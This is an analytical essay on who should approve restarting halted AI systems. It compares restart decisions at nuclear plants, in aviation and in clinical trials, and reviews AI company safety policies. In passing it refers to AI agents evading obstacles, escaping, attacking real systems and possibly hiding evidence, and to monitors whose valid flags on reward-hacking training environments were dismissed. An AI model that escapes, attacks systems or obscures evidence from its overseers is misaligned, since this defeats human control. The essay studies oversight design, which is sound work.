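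Daniel Kahneman became known for documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein for studying firefighters and nurses who made good decisions they couldn't explain. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The expert's environment must be regular enough that the cues she sees predict what follows, and she must have learned those cues through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. A fire commander who senses that a floor is about to collapse can meet both conditions, but someone who picks shares or makes long-range political forecasts generally can't, however experienced she is.

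Restarting crashed training jobs meets both conditions fairly well, because the same hardware faults recur and the engineer finds out within minutes whether the job is running. Deciding whether to restart an AI system after serious misbehaviour meets neither, because the signs that revealed trouble in one model may mean little in its successor, and there are few cases to learn from. The table of halts at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 has six rows, and it is possible that no one took part in more than two or three of the restarts.

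Feedback on these decisions is slow, ambiguous or missing. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until twelve days after its July restart, and it is still unclear whether the August restart was connected to September's escape. If a company keeps a system halted, it cannot observe what the system would have done after a restart. The bail researchers had the same problem with detained defendants, but they could compare many judges who saw similar cases, which a company making one decision about one model cannot do.

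Kahneman and Klein warn that people can feel as sure of a worthless intuition as of a sound one, so an expert's confidence can't substitute for these conditions. Skill in one part of a job also doesn't guarantee skill in another. A security engineer may be excellent at judging misconfigured networks but have no sense of whether a model will try to get around the next obstacle.

The two conditions apply to intuition, which a company need not rely on. A team that spends weeks reading logs, replaying the incident and trying to break its own repairs is reasoning from evidence, and anyone can check its steps. This is probably the best argument for human involvement in a large restart, since no formula could have done that investigation. But somebody still has to decide whether the evidence is enough, as with OpenAI's open-ended alignment condition in August, and that decision depends on the type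 of judgement that Kahneman and Klein would distrust.

### How approval becomes a formality

The judges and managers overruled a formula too often, but people can also agree with one too readily. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated verdict without checking it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested 27 radiologists for it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Each radiologist read 50 breast scans and assigned each a standard risk category, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

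| Radiologists' experience | Scans rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestions were right. When they were wrong, the very experienced radiologists did much better than the beginners but still misjudged more than half of the scans. This was a laboratory task with no patient waiting for the result, so the figures may not apply in a hospital. Even so, a reviewer who has seen only correct verdicts will look competent just by agreeing with them, and her record won't show whether she would catch a wrong one.

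People both overrule machines too often and trust them too much. In both cases, their agreement with the machine depends too little on whether it is right. Which error is more common probably depends on the work. A judge who meets each defendant learns many details that could seem to justify an exception, while someone looking at a screen of green ticks sees almost none.

Frequent false alarms can also slow people's responses. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that 99% of the clinical alarms on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these alarms a nurse had been exposed to in the previous two hours, the longer she took to respond to the next one. This effect is known as alarm fatigue. It is hard to blame the nurses for it, because a nurse who ran to every alarm on that ward would make 99 unnecessary trips for each useful one and have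 less time for her patients. An operator with a very sensitive AI monitor may create the same conditions for its staff.

#### Blame and incentives

An approver also has to think about what will happen to her if she is wrong. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received an algorithm's recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. She suggests that the recommendations reduced the personal consequences of mistakes for judges, who could point to them if a release went badly. McKay (2025) notes in *Who decides?* that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions of risk stayed the same.

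These judges may have been too harsh before, so greater leniency is not necessarily worse. But the change does mean that a recommendation can alter decisions without adding information. If the wholesaler's software displayed "restart recommended" above the four passes, the manager might approve more often, partly because some of the blame would then fall on the software.

More outside scrutiny may not improve people's judgement. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied judges standing for re-election. Just before the vote, these judges were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and the misconduct rate changed little throughout. An AI company's staff could react similarly while journalists are asking about an incident, holding back more systems without getting better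 at choosing which ones to hold back.

#### Responsibility without the means to judge

Some approvers would fail even if they were careful and well motivated, because they lack the information or the power to decide well. Their signature records who was responsible but adds no protection. OpenAI's leaders, for example, approved the July server repairs without understanding how agents were using the server. At the Salem nuclear plant in 1983, staff restarted a reactor without realising that its automatic shutdown had failed.

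Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argues that many laws and policies make this kind of failure likely. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some forbid fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green's first objection is that, on the available evidence, people can't provide the oversight these policies require. They do not reliably spot an algorithm's errors, and their overrides often make decisions worse.

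His second objection is that the promise of oversight makes a faulty algorithm easier to adopt. An agency can answer doubts about the algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it. When something goes wrong, the official takes the blame instead of the people who chose the algorithm and set her workload. By the same reasoning, an AI company could defend inadequate restart tests by saying that a senior person signs off every restart.

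Green does not conclude that people should be removed. He proposes that before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should show that using one is appropriate and that its planned form of oversight works in practice, then submit that case to public review. His argument only partly applies to restarts, because a halted AI system stays halted until somebody approves it, whereas a government algorithm's decision usually takes effect even if an official fails to review it. A careless reviewer who never approves a restart therefore causes delay rather than danger, but one who approves every restart is as dangerous as Green says.

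### People who supervise AI

There is much less evidence on how well people supervise AI agents, and a good part of it comes from the companies that sell the agents. Anthropic's engineering post *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 93% of the actions for which the agent asked permission. The company cites approval fatigue as a reason for handing some of these decisions to a classifier. Most actions a coding agent proposes are harmless, and an attentive user would approve them too, so the figure alone does not show carelessness. Measuring carelessness would require knowing how many harmful requests users approved.

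*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also from Anthropic, suggests that experienced users supervise differently rather than less. New users let the agent act without asking in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have stopped approving each step and started watching for trouble. It is unknown whether they interrupted at the right moments. Watching also works less well for actions that take effect immediately, such as sending an email.

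The most direct evidence on dismissed warnings comes from Anthropic's 2026 review of training environments. Automated monitors flagged environments that might be teaching a model to cheat, and a person then had to decide whether each flag was valid. Anthropic later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed valid flags as false positives, and that flawed environments had stayed in training too long.

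In these cases the automated check correctly flagged the environments, and the reviewers who were supposed to correct its mistakes wrongly kept them in use. Automatically excluding every flagged environment would have prevented this, but it would also have excluded sound environments, perhaps many. Anthropic hopes to make its detection more precise by working more closely with the staff who own the environments, which implies that a fair number of flags were wrong. Reviewers who had seen many wrong flags may have come to expect them, as the nurses did.

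That explanation is a guess, since Anthropic gives no reason for the dismissals. It also doesn't report how many flags its reviewers handled, what share of their dismissals were mistaken, or how much time they had for each flag. Correct dismissals kept useful environments in training, so without those numbers nobody can tell whether the reviewers did more harm than good. Anthropic is responding to this failure of judgement by tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which gives reviewers less discretion. It also concedes that some flawed environments were never flagged, and stricter dismissal criteria won't help with those.

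### From thousands of predictions to a handful of restarts

The formulas that beat judges and managers were based on records of past outcomes. The company that sold the hiring test had matched applicants' answers with their later performance, and researchers could then check the ratings against tens of thousands of hires. Nobody has a comparable record of AI systems restarted after serious incidents, so a company's criteria for such a restart are themselves a product of expert judgement, written down in advance. Writing the criteria down makes decisions consistent, but this doesn't help if the criteria test for the wrong things.

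Several of the successful formulas in the older studies were crude. Burgess did not calculate the best weight for each of his 21 facts, and the weights in the electroshock study came from the researcher's reading of earlier work. Both formulas still beat the experts overall, so a restart checklist might outperform unaided judgement even if nobody has fitted it to data. But parole boards and psychiatrists had seen many cases and knew roughly which facts mattered. Engineers may not know which facts to put on a checklist for a new kind of model that looks for ways round obstacles.

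Broken legs are also likely to be more common after an AI incident than in a bail court. In the earlier example, ten cases in 1,000 contained a fact that the formula did not cover, and the reviewer did more harm than good. If there were 150 such cases and everything else stayed the same, she would repair about 143 decisions and spoil 34. She would do more good than harm even if she noticed only one in five of the uncovered facts. The case against human overrides therefore depends on how complete the formula is, and checks on AI systems have had large gaps. But this calculation assumes that her rate of false exceptions stays at 5%, and that rate could easily rise when everything about a case is unfamiliar.

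It is also much harder to find out who is good at restart decisions. The researchers could identify the skilled 10% of judges only because each judge had made many decisions and the court had assigned cases almost at random. Suppose one person decides correctly 90% of the time and another 80%. With a standard statistical test, you would need about 200 decisions from each of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If each made one major restart decision a month, that would take more than 16 years. A company choosing an approver will have to go by seniority and reputation, but experience was almost no help in identifying the skilled judges.

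The kinds of mistakes people make probably transfer better than the numbers. People who decide on restarts are likely to overreact to a vivid incident, defer to a recommendation that protects them and grow tired of false alarms, since judges, radiologists and nurses each do at least one of these. How much harm this does is unknown for large restarts, but it could be measured for smaller, more frequent decisions. Anthropic's reviewers rule on many training environments, and later inspection can show which ones were flawed. The company could calculate from those records how often a dismissal was wrong and whether some reviewers are better than others.

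## Who decides on restart in other hazardous industries?

AI companies have made only a handful of major restart decisions, but nuclear plants, aviation regulators, factories and clinical trials have decades of practice. In all of these, a person decides whether work resumes, whereas a power-line recloser restores power automatically and trading in a paused share restarts by itself. Written rules restrict that person much more in some cases than in others.

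### The restart at Salem

If sensors in a nuclear reactor detect a problem, the protection system signals two circuit breakers to open. Opening either one cuts the electric power that holds up the control rods, which then drop into the core and shut down, or "trip", the reactor. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand, but no automatic system restarts it.

On 22 February 1983, Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey lost part of its electricity supply, and control room alarms went off. A supervisor ordered a manual shutdown (trip) of the reactor. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back first. Meanwhile, the protection system sent its own trip signal, but neither of the reactor's trip breakers opened. The manual command opened them 3.6 seconds after the automatic signal, and the staff did not notice that the automatic trip had failed.

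Staff could have found out the same day, because the plant's computer had printed a timed list of events. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC (1983), wrote in a letter to Senator Joseph Biden that staff had checked the order of events on the list but not the intervals between them. No procedure required them to check the timing. They focused on the other faults they knew about, and on 23 February the assistant general manager approved a restart, convinced that the plant's problems had been understood and corrected.

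Two days later, with the reactor at 12% power, the water level in one steam generator fell too low. The breakers again failed to open on the automatic signal, and the operators tripped the reactor by hand within about half a minute. They took roughly half an hour to realise that the automatic system had failed. The next day, after questions from NRC staff, the plant's engineers went back to the earlier printout and found the first failure.

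Neither event seriously threatened the public, because the reactor was at low power and the operators acted quickly. The danger was much greater at full power. NRC's *Generic Implications of ATWS Events at the Salem Nuclear Plant* warns that such a failure could end in a core melt. (ATWS, short for "anticipated transient without scram", is the industry's term for a reactor that fails to shut down on demand.)

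Automation bias may have played a part, since everyone expected the automatic system to work. But the staff's review was also too narrow, because they worked out why the reactor had needed to stop without checking whether the equipment that should have stopped it had worked. An AI company could make the same mistake if an engineer halted an agent just after a monitor should have done so.

The NRC had been using an estimate of 3 failures to trip per 100,000 demands, which would put the probability of two independent failures in a row at about one in a billion. These two failures were not independent, because the fault that caused the first was still there on 25 February. A system's usual failure rate is a poor guide to the risk of restarting it after an incident until someone has shown that the fault is gone.

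### What Salem had to fix

The owner of the Salem nuclear plant could not restart the reactor a second time on its own authority. NRC's *Salem Restart Status Report* (1983) groups the necessary changes under equipment, operators and management, and lists the actions that the owner had to complete before restart.

The failed part was a small device that turns the loss of an electrical signal into a mechanical push on the breaker. Investigators blamed wear, dirt and poor lubrication together. Staff had serviced the devices in January but classed the work as unrelated to safety, so nobody from quality assurance checked it. Both breakers then worked on 20 February, two days before they failed.

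The owner fitted new devices. The manufacturer tripped each one 25 times before delivery, and the plant tripped it another ten times after installation. The NRC wanted any device rejected if it failed once. By the calculation used earlier for clean tests, 35 trips without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 8%, and a rate of 8% would be far too high for a reactor. But engineers could also measure the force needed to open each breaker, and the NRC set a limit of 31 ounces. One breaker had needed 38. This measurement tested the suspected mechanism directly, so the case for restarting did not depend on the trips alone.

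The investigators had lost some evidence by then. Soon after the second failure, somebody lubricated all but one of the failed devices, and nobody could make those fail again. The remaining one was damaged before the investigators could inspect it.

The NRC was also dissatisfied with the operators' retraining. It checked five randomly chosen exam papers and found that only one trainee had correctly listed the seven steps for a manual shutdown. It asked for practice in the control room as well as written tests, and for remedial help for trainees who needed it.

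The NRC's commissioners allowed the restart that spring and proposed a penalty of $850,000, which the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* describes as the largest up to then. Commissioner Victor Gilinsky was not confident that the NRC had identified and resolved the underlying causes. He added that the documents behind the decision left out some of the most important safety violations, which the NRC's enforcement action later included. His objection appears in the same letter as the majority's view.

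### The review that every plant then needed

In July 1983 the NRC sent Generic Letter 83-28 to all operators of US reactors. Its covering text, *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (1983), calls for procedures to ensure that the causes of unplanned shutdowns and the response of safety equipment are "fully understood prior to plant restart".

NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1* gives the guidelines by which the regulator judged each plant's procedure. Before a restart, the review team should have:

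- found the root cause and the sequence of events
- corrected the cause, at least for the near term
- confirmed that the major safety systems responded within their limits
- found no new safety concern, such as a fault that occurs much more often than expected

The team should have at least two members. One is a manager at shift supervisor level or above who holds, or has held, a senior operator's licence. The other is an engineer trained to analyse how the plant behaves during an upset. Either can block the restart.

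If a criterion is not met or one of the two reviewers disagrees, a review committee that did not carry out the first assessment decides whether to restart. The fixed criteria therefore mainly determine who decides. When the cause is known and the equipment worked, people close to the event can approve a restart quickly.

At the Salem nuclear plant, the operations manager could approve a restart in clear cases. If the cause was uncertain or the performance of any equipment was in doubt, the plant needed an investigation, a committee review and the general manager's approval before restarting. The NRC asked why the general manager, who was responsible for the whole plant, did not approve every restart. It accepted the answer that the general manager or his assistant would always know about an event and could overrule the operations manager.

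*Post Trip Review*, another plant's procedure, makes the same division with a single yes-or-no question. Staff must say whether they have positively identified and corrected the cause of the trip and any malfunction of important equipment, and identified the limits in the plant's operating licence that apply. If so, the shift supervisor can restart the reactor with the operations superintendent's agreement. If not, the duty plant manager decides. If the cause is still unknown after eight hours, two more senior people must review the case.

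The NRC's third criterion would have required Salem's staff to check the breakers on 22 February. They would still have needed to understand the printout, and the NRC found that the people who usually reviewed these events were not familiar enough with its timing. Until the plant improved the reviewers' training and the printout itself, a specialist in instruments and controls had to read the printout before every restart.

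The NRC leaves an ordinary restart to the plant, although its inspectors may check that staff have resolved the problem, for instance by attending review committee meetings. When serious problems have shut a plant down, the regulator itself identifies the necessary actions and verifies the owner's repairs, under a procedure in its inspection manual. In the 2001 version, an oversight panel advised an NRC regional administrator on whether to approve the restart. The NRC's own standards were not always clear. *Nuclear Regulation* (1989), a report by the congressional auditor GAO, judged the NRC's restart actions reasonable but said criteria were needed.

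### The 737 MAX after the first crash

The Salem reactor had already stopped when people had to decide whether to restart it. After a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had to decide whether to let hundreds of other aircraft of the same model keep flying.

The aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor on the fuselage indicated that the nose was too high. On the Lion Air flight, the sensor gave a false reading. The FAA issued an emergency instruction to airlines on 7 November, according to FlightGlobal, to help pilots recognise and counter the fault. In December the agency estimated how dangerous the aircraft would be without a permanent fix.

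After the first 737 MAX crash, an FAA review projected 15.4 more crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's service life (The Columbian, *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*). The projection covered a lifetime fleet of 4,800 aircraft (Roll Call, *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash*, 2019). The FAA had also concluded that 99 of every 100 crews could follow the new instruction and react correctly within ten seconds, a figure a congressman cited at a hearing (AINonline, *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes*, 2019).

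The estimate of 15.4 crashes covered 4,800 aircraft flying for 30 years, but the FAA was only deciding whether the aircraft could fly until Boeing had changed the software, which the company expected to take months. The risk over those months might have seemed tolerable, as a rough calculation, which is not the FAA's own, shows. Spread evenly, 15.4 crashes come to one per 9,400 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 of the aircraft were in service by March 2019, so they flew for less than 150 aircraft-years in the four and a half months after the Lion Air crash. On those figures, the chance of another crash in that time was below 2%.

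An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, bringing the number of people killed in the two MAX crashes to 346. The estimate of crash risk was probably much too low, although the crashes could also have been very bad luck. The first had happened within 18 months of the model entering service, when the fleet was even smaller.

The assumption about pilots was a weak point. If crashes rise in proportion to the share of crews who fail to react in time, a failure rate of 5 in 100 instead of 1 in 100 would raise the projected number of crashes from 15 to 77. Boeing had evidence that the assumption was optimistic, which it did not share with the FAA. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, one of the company's own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator in 2012 and found the result "catastrophic".

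Boeing also had a financial reason to assume that pilots needed little preparation. It had agreed to pay Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if Southwest's pilots could not switch freely between the old and new models, and it had promised airlines that pilots would not need simulator training.

The FAA's staff made their own misjudgement. In February 2019, two months after the agency's estimate, its head of aviation safety told members of Congress that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" and blamed the pilots' poor performance. That is hard to reconcile with a forecast of 15 more crashes. That May, the FAA's *Status of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2019) defended the agency's response and called its approach "fact-based, data-driven decision making". In its account of a later independent review of the method, The Columbian described "subjective judgments in place of data". The calculation was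 precise, but it relied on a person's estimate of how other people would react.

### How the MAX returned to service

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after regulators in China, Europe and elsewhere had done so, and kept it grounded for 20 months. In December 2019 the FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, said the aircraft would not fly again until 2020, which ended Boeing's hope of approval that month, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019).

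Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors instead of relying on one, to act only once for each high reading, and to leave pilots enough control to overpower it. FAA pilots and engineers tested the revised aircraft in flight over three days in the summer of 2020. In August the agency published the changes it proposed to require and invited public comment.

In September, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union had airline pilots with different levels of experience try the proposed training. This tested how ordinary crews would cope, which the 2018 estimate had assumed. Boeing had dropped its opposition to simulator training in January, and the FAA made such training compulsory.

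Dickson, a former airline pilot, flew the aircraft himself on 30 September and signed the order ending the grounding on 18 November 2020. One uneventful flight provides almost no evidence about a rare failure, but it did put his reputation behind the approval. Before returning to service, each stored aircraft still needed the new software, wiring changes, a sensor test and a flight without passengers, and its pilots needed the training. Boeing had previously been able to certify newly built aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but the agency now inspected each new MAX itself. Other countries decided separately, and the European regulator did not approve the aircraft's return until January 2021.

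### Resetting a machine without starting it

Restarting a factory machine after an emergency stop involves far less paperwork. A worker hits a red button, the machine stops, and the button stays down until somebody releases it, usually by twisting. Under the international standards for emergency stops, ISO 13850 and IEC 60204-1, releasing the button must only make a restart possible, and someone must then give a separate start command. European machinery law contains the same rule.

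For example, one worker might press the stop button on a packaging machine and reach in to clear a jam. A second worker might then come back from a break, see the button down and release it. If releasing the button resumed the interrupted cycle, the machine could crush the first worker's arm. The second worker may have been right that the button no longer needed to be down, but didn't know why it had been pressed or where everyone was.

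Similar rules apply when a safety device, such as a light beam across an entrance, has stopped a machine. The standard for safety controls, ISO 13849-1, calls for a deliberate reset by hand, from outside the danger zone and with a good view into it. The reset may work only if the safety functions are operating, and it must not itself cause movement. The 2006 edition specified that the reset takes effect when the person lets go of the button, so a button jammed or taped down cannot trigger a reset.

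These requirements automate the checks that a circuit can make and rely on a person to check that nobody is in the way, but they can't ensure that the person looks. A worker who resets and starts the same machine fifty times a week may come to do both in one quick movement, in which case requiring two separate steps no longer protects anyone.

US workplace rules give workers who are at risk during maintenance a veto over restarting the machine. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the machine's power switch, and normally nobody else may remove it. If four people are inside, the machine stays off until all four have come out and taken off their locks. The supervisor does not have to know where the workers are, because each one decides only about their own safety.

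Under a similar rule, OpenAI's repair of its package server in July 2026 would only have made a restart possible. Someone would still have had to decide whether the agents were fit to resume, and that person would have needed to know about the agents' message board.

### Stopping a clinical trial

A large clinical trial can run for years, and one treatment may begin to look better long before the end. Continuing could deprive half the patients of a better treatment, but stopping too soon could lead doctors to adopt one that doesn't work. Many trials therefore have an independent data monitoring committee, usually made up of doctors and statisticians, which sees the results by treatment group while the researchers and the sponsor do not. The committee recommends whether to continue, and the sponsor normally makes the final decision.

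Researchers commonly accept a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none. If they test at that level five times during a trial and stop at the first positive result, the risk rises to about 14%. A stopping boundary prevents this increase by requiring stronger evidence at the early tests.

The O'Brien-Fleming boundary is a common choice. Let Z be the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance. With five equally spaced looks, the boundary at look k is

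Z = 2.04 × √(5/k)

| Look | Share of the data collected | Z needed to cross | Equivalent p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0084 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.023 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.041 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the treatments were equally good. It has to be about 8,000 times smaller at the first look than at the last. The risk of a false positive over all five looks stays at 5%.

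The trial's designers set the boundary before they see any results, so it has the main advantage of fixed criteria. But committees treat it as guidance, because it usually covers a single outcome, while they also see side effects, deaths from other causes, missing data and the results of other trials. A treatment could cross the boundary for preventing heart attacks while causing dangerous falls.

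SPRINT, a US trial of about 9,400 people that published its results in 2015, tested whether people at high risk of heart disease do better if doctors lower their systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 120 instead of below 140. The benefit of the lower target crossed the monitoring boundary at one review, and the trial continued. The benefit crossed the boundary again at the next review, and the committee then recommended telling the participants. The director of the government institute that sponsored the trial accepted the recommendation in August 2015.

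Waiting for a second crossing guards against a fluke, and it probably made the result more convincing to doctors. But it also left patients in the ordinary group at higher risk for longer. Major heart problems, strokes and related deaths occurred at 2.19% a year with the ordinary target and 1.65% with the lower one. With about 4,700 people in the ordinary group, each extra month meant roughly two more of these events than the lower target would have produced. The committee could weigh this harm because it could see both groups, an advantage that a company with a halted AI system lacks.

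### How far the lessons reach AI

At both Salem and the FAA, the people who decided lacked a fact that somebody else had or that nobody had looked up. Salem's manager did not know about the 3.6 seconds, and the FAA did not know about Boeing's test pilot. OpenAI's leaders were in a similar position when they approved the server repairs in July. Another signature would not have helped any of them. The better remedies got the missing information to the people deciding, by having a specialist read the printout or by putting airline pilots in a simulator. An AI company can do much the same, for example by requiring someone who has read the agents' messages to agree to a restart.

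The nuclear rule that the cause must be understood is harder to apply to AI. Investigators at Salem could take the breaker apart, and all the causes they suspected came with age, so they could expect a new part to work. They also had a number, 31 ounces, that was closely related to the failure. Nobody can yet examine a model's internals and measure its tendency to look for ways round an obstacle, and retraining, unlike fitting a new part, can change other behaviour too. Under the NRC's guidelines, Anthropic's summer restarts would have gone to an independent committee, because the company did not yet know why its models had attacked real systems.

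No regulator like the NRC or the FAA has the power to approve each restart at an AI company. METR and Redwood Research could criticise OpenAI's monitoring but could not keep a training run halted. Still, a regulator's independence does not guarantee a sound decision. The FAA relied on Boeing for information and let the MAX fly for four months too long, and by Gilinsky's account the NRC approved Salem's restart on incomplete documents. An independent body can refuse a restart that the company badly wants, but it needs its own access to the evidence to judge when to refuse.

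The comparison with AI is weakest for testing. An AI model may detect that it is being tested, but a breaker cannot, so one that trips correctly 25 times on a test bench should do the same in the plant, barring dirt and wear. Pilots are the closest equivalent to a model, since a crew in a simulator expects something to fail and may react faster than a crew on an ordinary morning flight. Unlike the pilots, though, an AI model that resumes training changes after the test.

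## What do company policies and the law require before a restart?

After an unplanned shutdown, staff at a US nuclear plant have to complete a written review before they restart the reactor. Airlines could not fly a grounded 737 MAX until they had made the changes the FAA ordered. AI companies face very few rules of this kind. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveys forty laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping possible. None of the forty establishes who may authorise a return to service, or on what evidence.

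Many of these texts regulate when a company may release a model or continue developing it, and some of those rules could apply to a restart. But they deal mainly with a new model's capabilities, while a restart also depends on what the model has already done and whether anyone has fixed the cause.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two overlapping policies. The Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, governs how the company handles the most serious risks from its models. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, documents how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. It describes the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of OpenAI's approach (OpenAI, 2026).

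OpenAI's Preparedness Framework comes closest to setting a fixed restart condition. If a model reaches the "Critical" level of capability, OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Specifying safeguards is easier than building and testing them, so the company could arguably meet this condition with a good plan. The condition also depends only on capability, so a weaker model that broke into another company's servers would not trigger it.

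The newer framework has a more general rule about residual risk, the risk that remains after OpenAI has applied its safeguards. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development and internal use if that risk is acceptable, but does not deploy it without further safeguards if the risk is too high. This wording fits a restart about as well as a first release. OpenAI gives no figure for an acceptable risk, and it decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

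To help with that judgement, the framework sorts capabilities into tiers. For example, a model in the second tier for loss of control can reliably evade several detection methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory and expects they may change substantially. The standard for the type of behaviour that led to the 2026 halts is therefore still unsettled.

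OpenAI's incident plan includes some of the same steps as a nuclear plant's review. Response teams contain the incident and look for its root cause, scope and impact, and OpenAI then works on longer-term fixes. Unlike the nuclear review, the plan does not require the system to stay halted until these steps are complete. OpenAI could follow the plan and still resume training before it knew everything its agents had done, as it did in October.

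A serious incident can also oblige OpenAI to reassess a model it offers in the EU. If the company has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the model's risks no longer holds, it carries out a new risk assessment and updates its report on the model. This is close to requiring a new justification after an incident, but the framework does not specify whether the model may keep running during the reassessment.

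OpenAI's policies are clearer about who decides on a release. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. For models in the EU, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee the risks. Neither policy explicitly applies these roles to restarts, which may be why OpenAI promised in August to clarify who approves "restoration" after an incident. Neither policy gives anyone outside the company a veto.

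### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's equivalent of the Preparedness Framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy. The version that took effect in July 2026 distinguishes three scenarios based on what competitors are doing. In two of them, Anthropic commits to "delay AI development and deployment as needed". Under this wording, the company judges how long the delay should last and what evidence is enough to end it. Perez found nothing in the policy about stopping a model that is already running.

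Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who coordinates work on the policy's goals across the company. But according to Perez, no one there, including that officer, has the stated job of approving a return to service, so no one has a stated power to overrule such an approval either.

The policy recognises that once AI systems can automate research, they might do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and might also be good at hiding evidence, which could affect future restarts. Anthropic recommends that such analyses meet "very high evidentiary standards". Perez calls this a poor response to a system that can obscure the evidence. The concern is not remote, since Anthropic already relied on Claude to read millions of transcripts after its models attacked real systems.

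The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also bases decisions on residual risk. One factor is the likelihood that a model's safeguards will be "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", which would be highly relevant after an incident because the company would have an actual case of a safeguard failing. But the framework's only response to an unacceptable risk is to withhold the model from deployment, which it describes as a judgement made beforehand. It has no procedure for halting a model already in use, and so no criteria or approver for restarting one.

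### The dispute over binding criteria

Many readers understood earlier versions of Anthropic's policy as a promise to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, even if its competitors carried on. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and moved away from hard commitments of this sort.

Critics of such changes argue that a company under commercial pressure will find reasons to relax its standards, so it should set them in advance and leave as little room for interpretation as possible. By the same reasoning, a company should write its restart criteria before an incident.

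A co-author of the February revision accepts that flexible policies leave room for motivated reasoning, but argues that fixed requirements had distorted Anthropic's safety work. The old policy required strong protection of model weights against theft. Anthropic put a lot of effort into limiting how quickly data could leave its network, which makes files as large as model weights harder to steal. The co-author considers this a reasonable bet, but worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from many smaller and duller security improvements.

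The next level of the old policy was even harder to meet. Anthropic expected that it might have to protect its weights against state-backed attackers within about two years, and the author saw no plausible way to do so without stopping development, perhaps for years. Staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement did not take effect soon. A strict rule is not supposed to lead to either choice. The author also warns that people who think a rule is unreasonable tend to satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose.

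Even so, the author credits the old policy with pushing Anthropic to make its models much more resistant to jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards) aimed at getting help with chemical or biological weapons. This needed work from many teams with other priorities, and the author doubts they would have coordinated it without a written goal. Fixed requirements seem to have worked well for achievable goals but badly when nobody knew how to meet them.

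The author's other objection is that a company can spend a long time unable to show that its models are either safe or dangerous. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping with such weapons was low. More than nine months later, after considerable research that included a randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

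A halted system can end up in the same position. A rule that requires proof of safety before a restart may keep a harmless system off for months, while a rule that requires proof of danger to keep it off may let the operator restart it with the fault still present. If the matter is left to judgement, the person deciding still has to settle which side bears the burden of proof, but she does so later, when she knows the consequences of delay.

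The objection to predicting years ahead is weaker for restarts than for long-term development. Anthropic's old policy had to specify protections for models that did not exist yet. After an incident, staff know which model failed and roughly how, so they can write specific tests before they see the results. Well before an incident, they can also decide who approves a restart and what that person must read first, since neither decision requires predicting the technology. The author's experience gives little reason to leave those undecided.

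The critics' position also has a weakness, because a company can rewrite its own policy, as Anthropic did. A company keeps such a commitment largely because breaking or abandoning it would be embarrassing. That embarrassment may be enough to delay a bad decision for a week, but Anthropic's revision shows that it does not prevent a considered change of mind.

### When a rival takes more risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes an exception that allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

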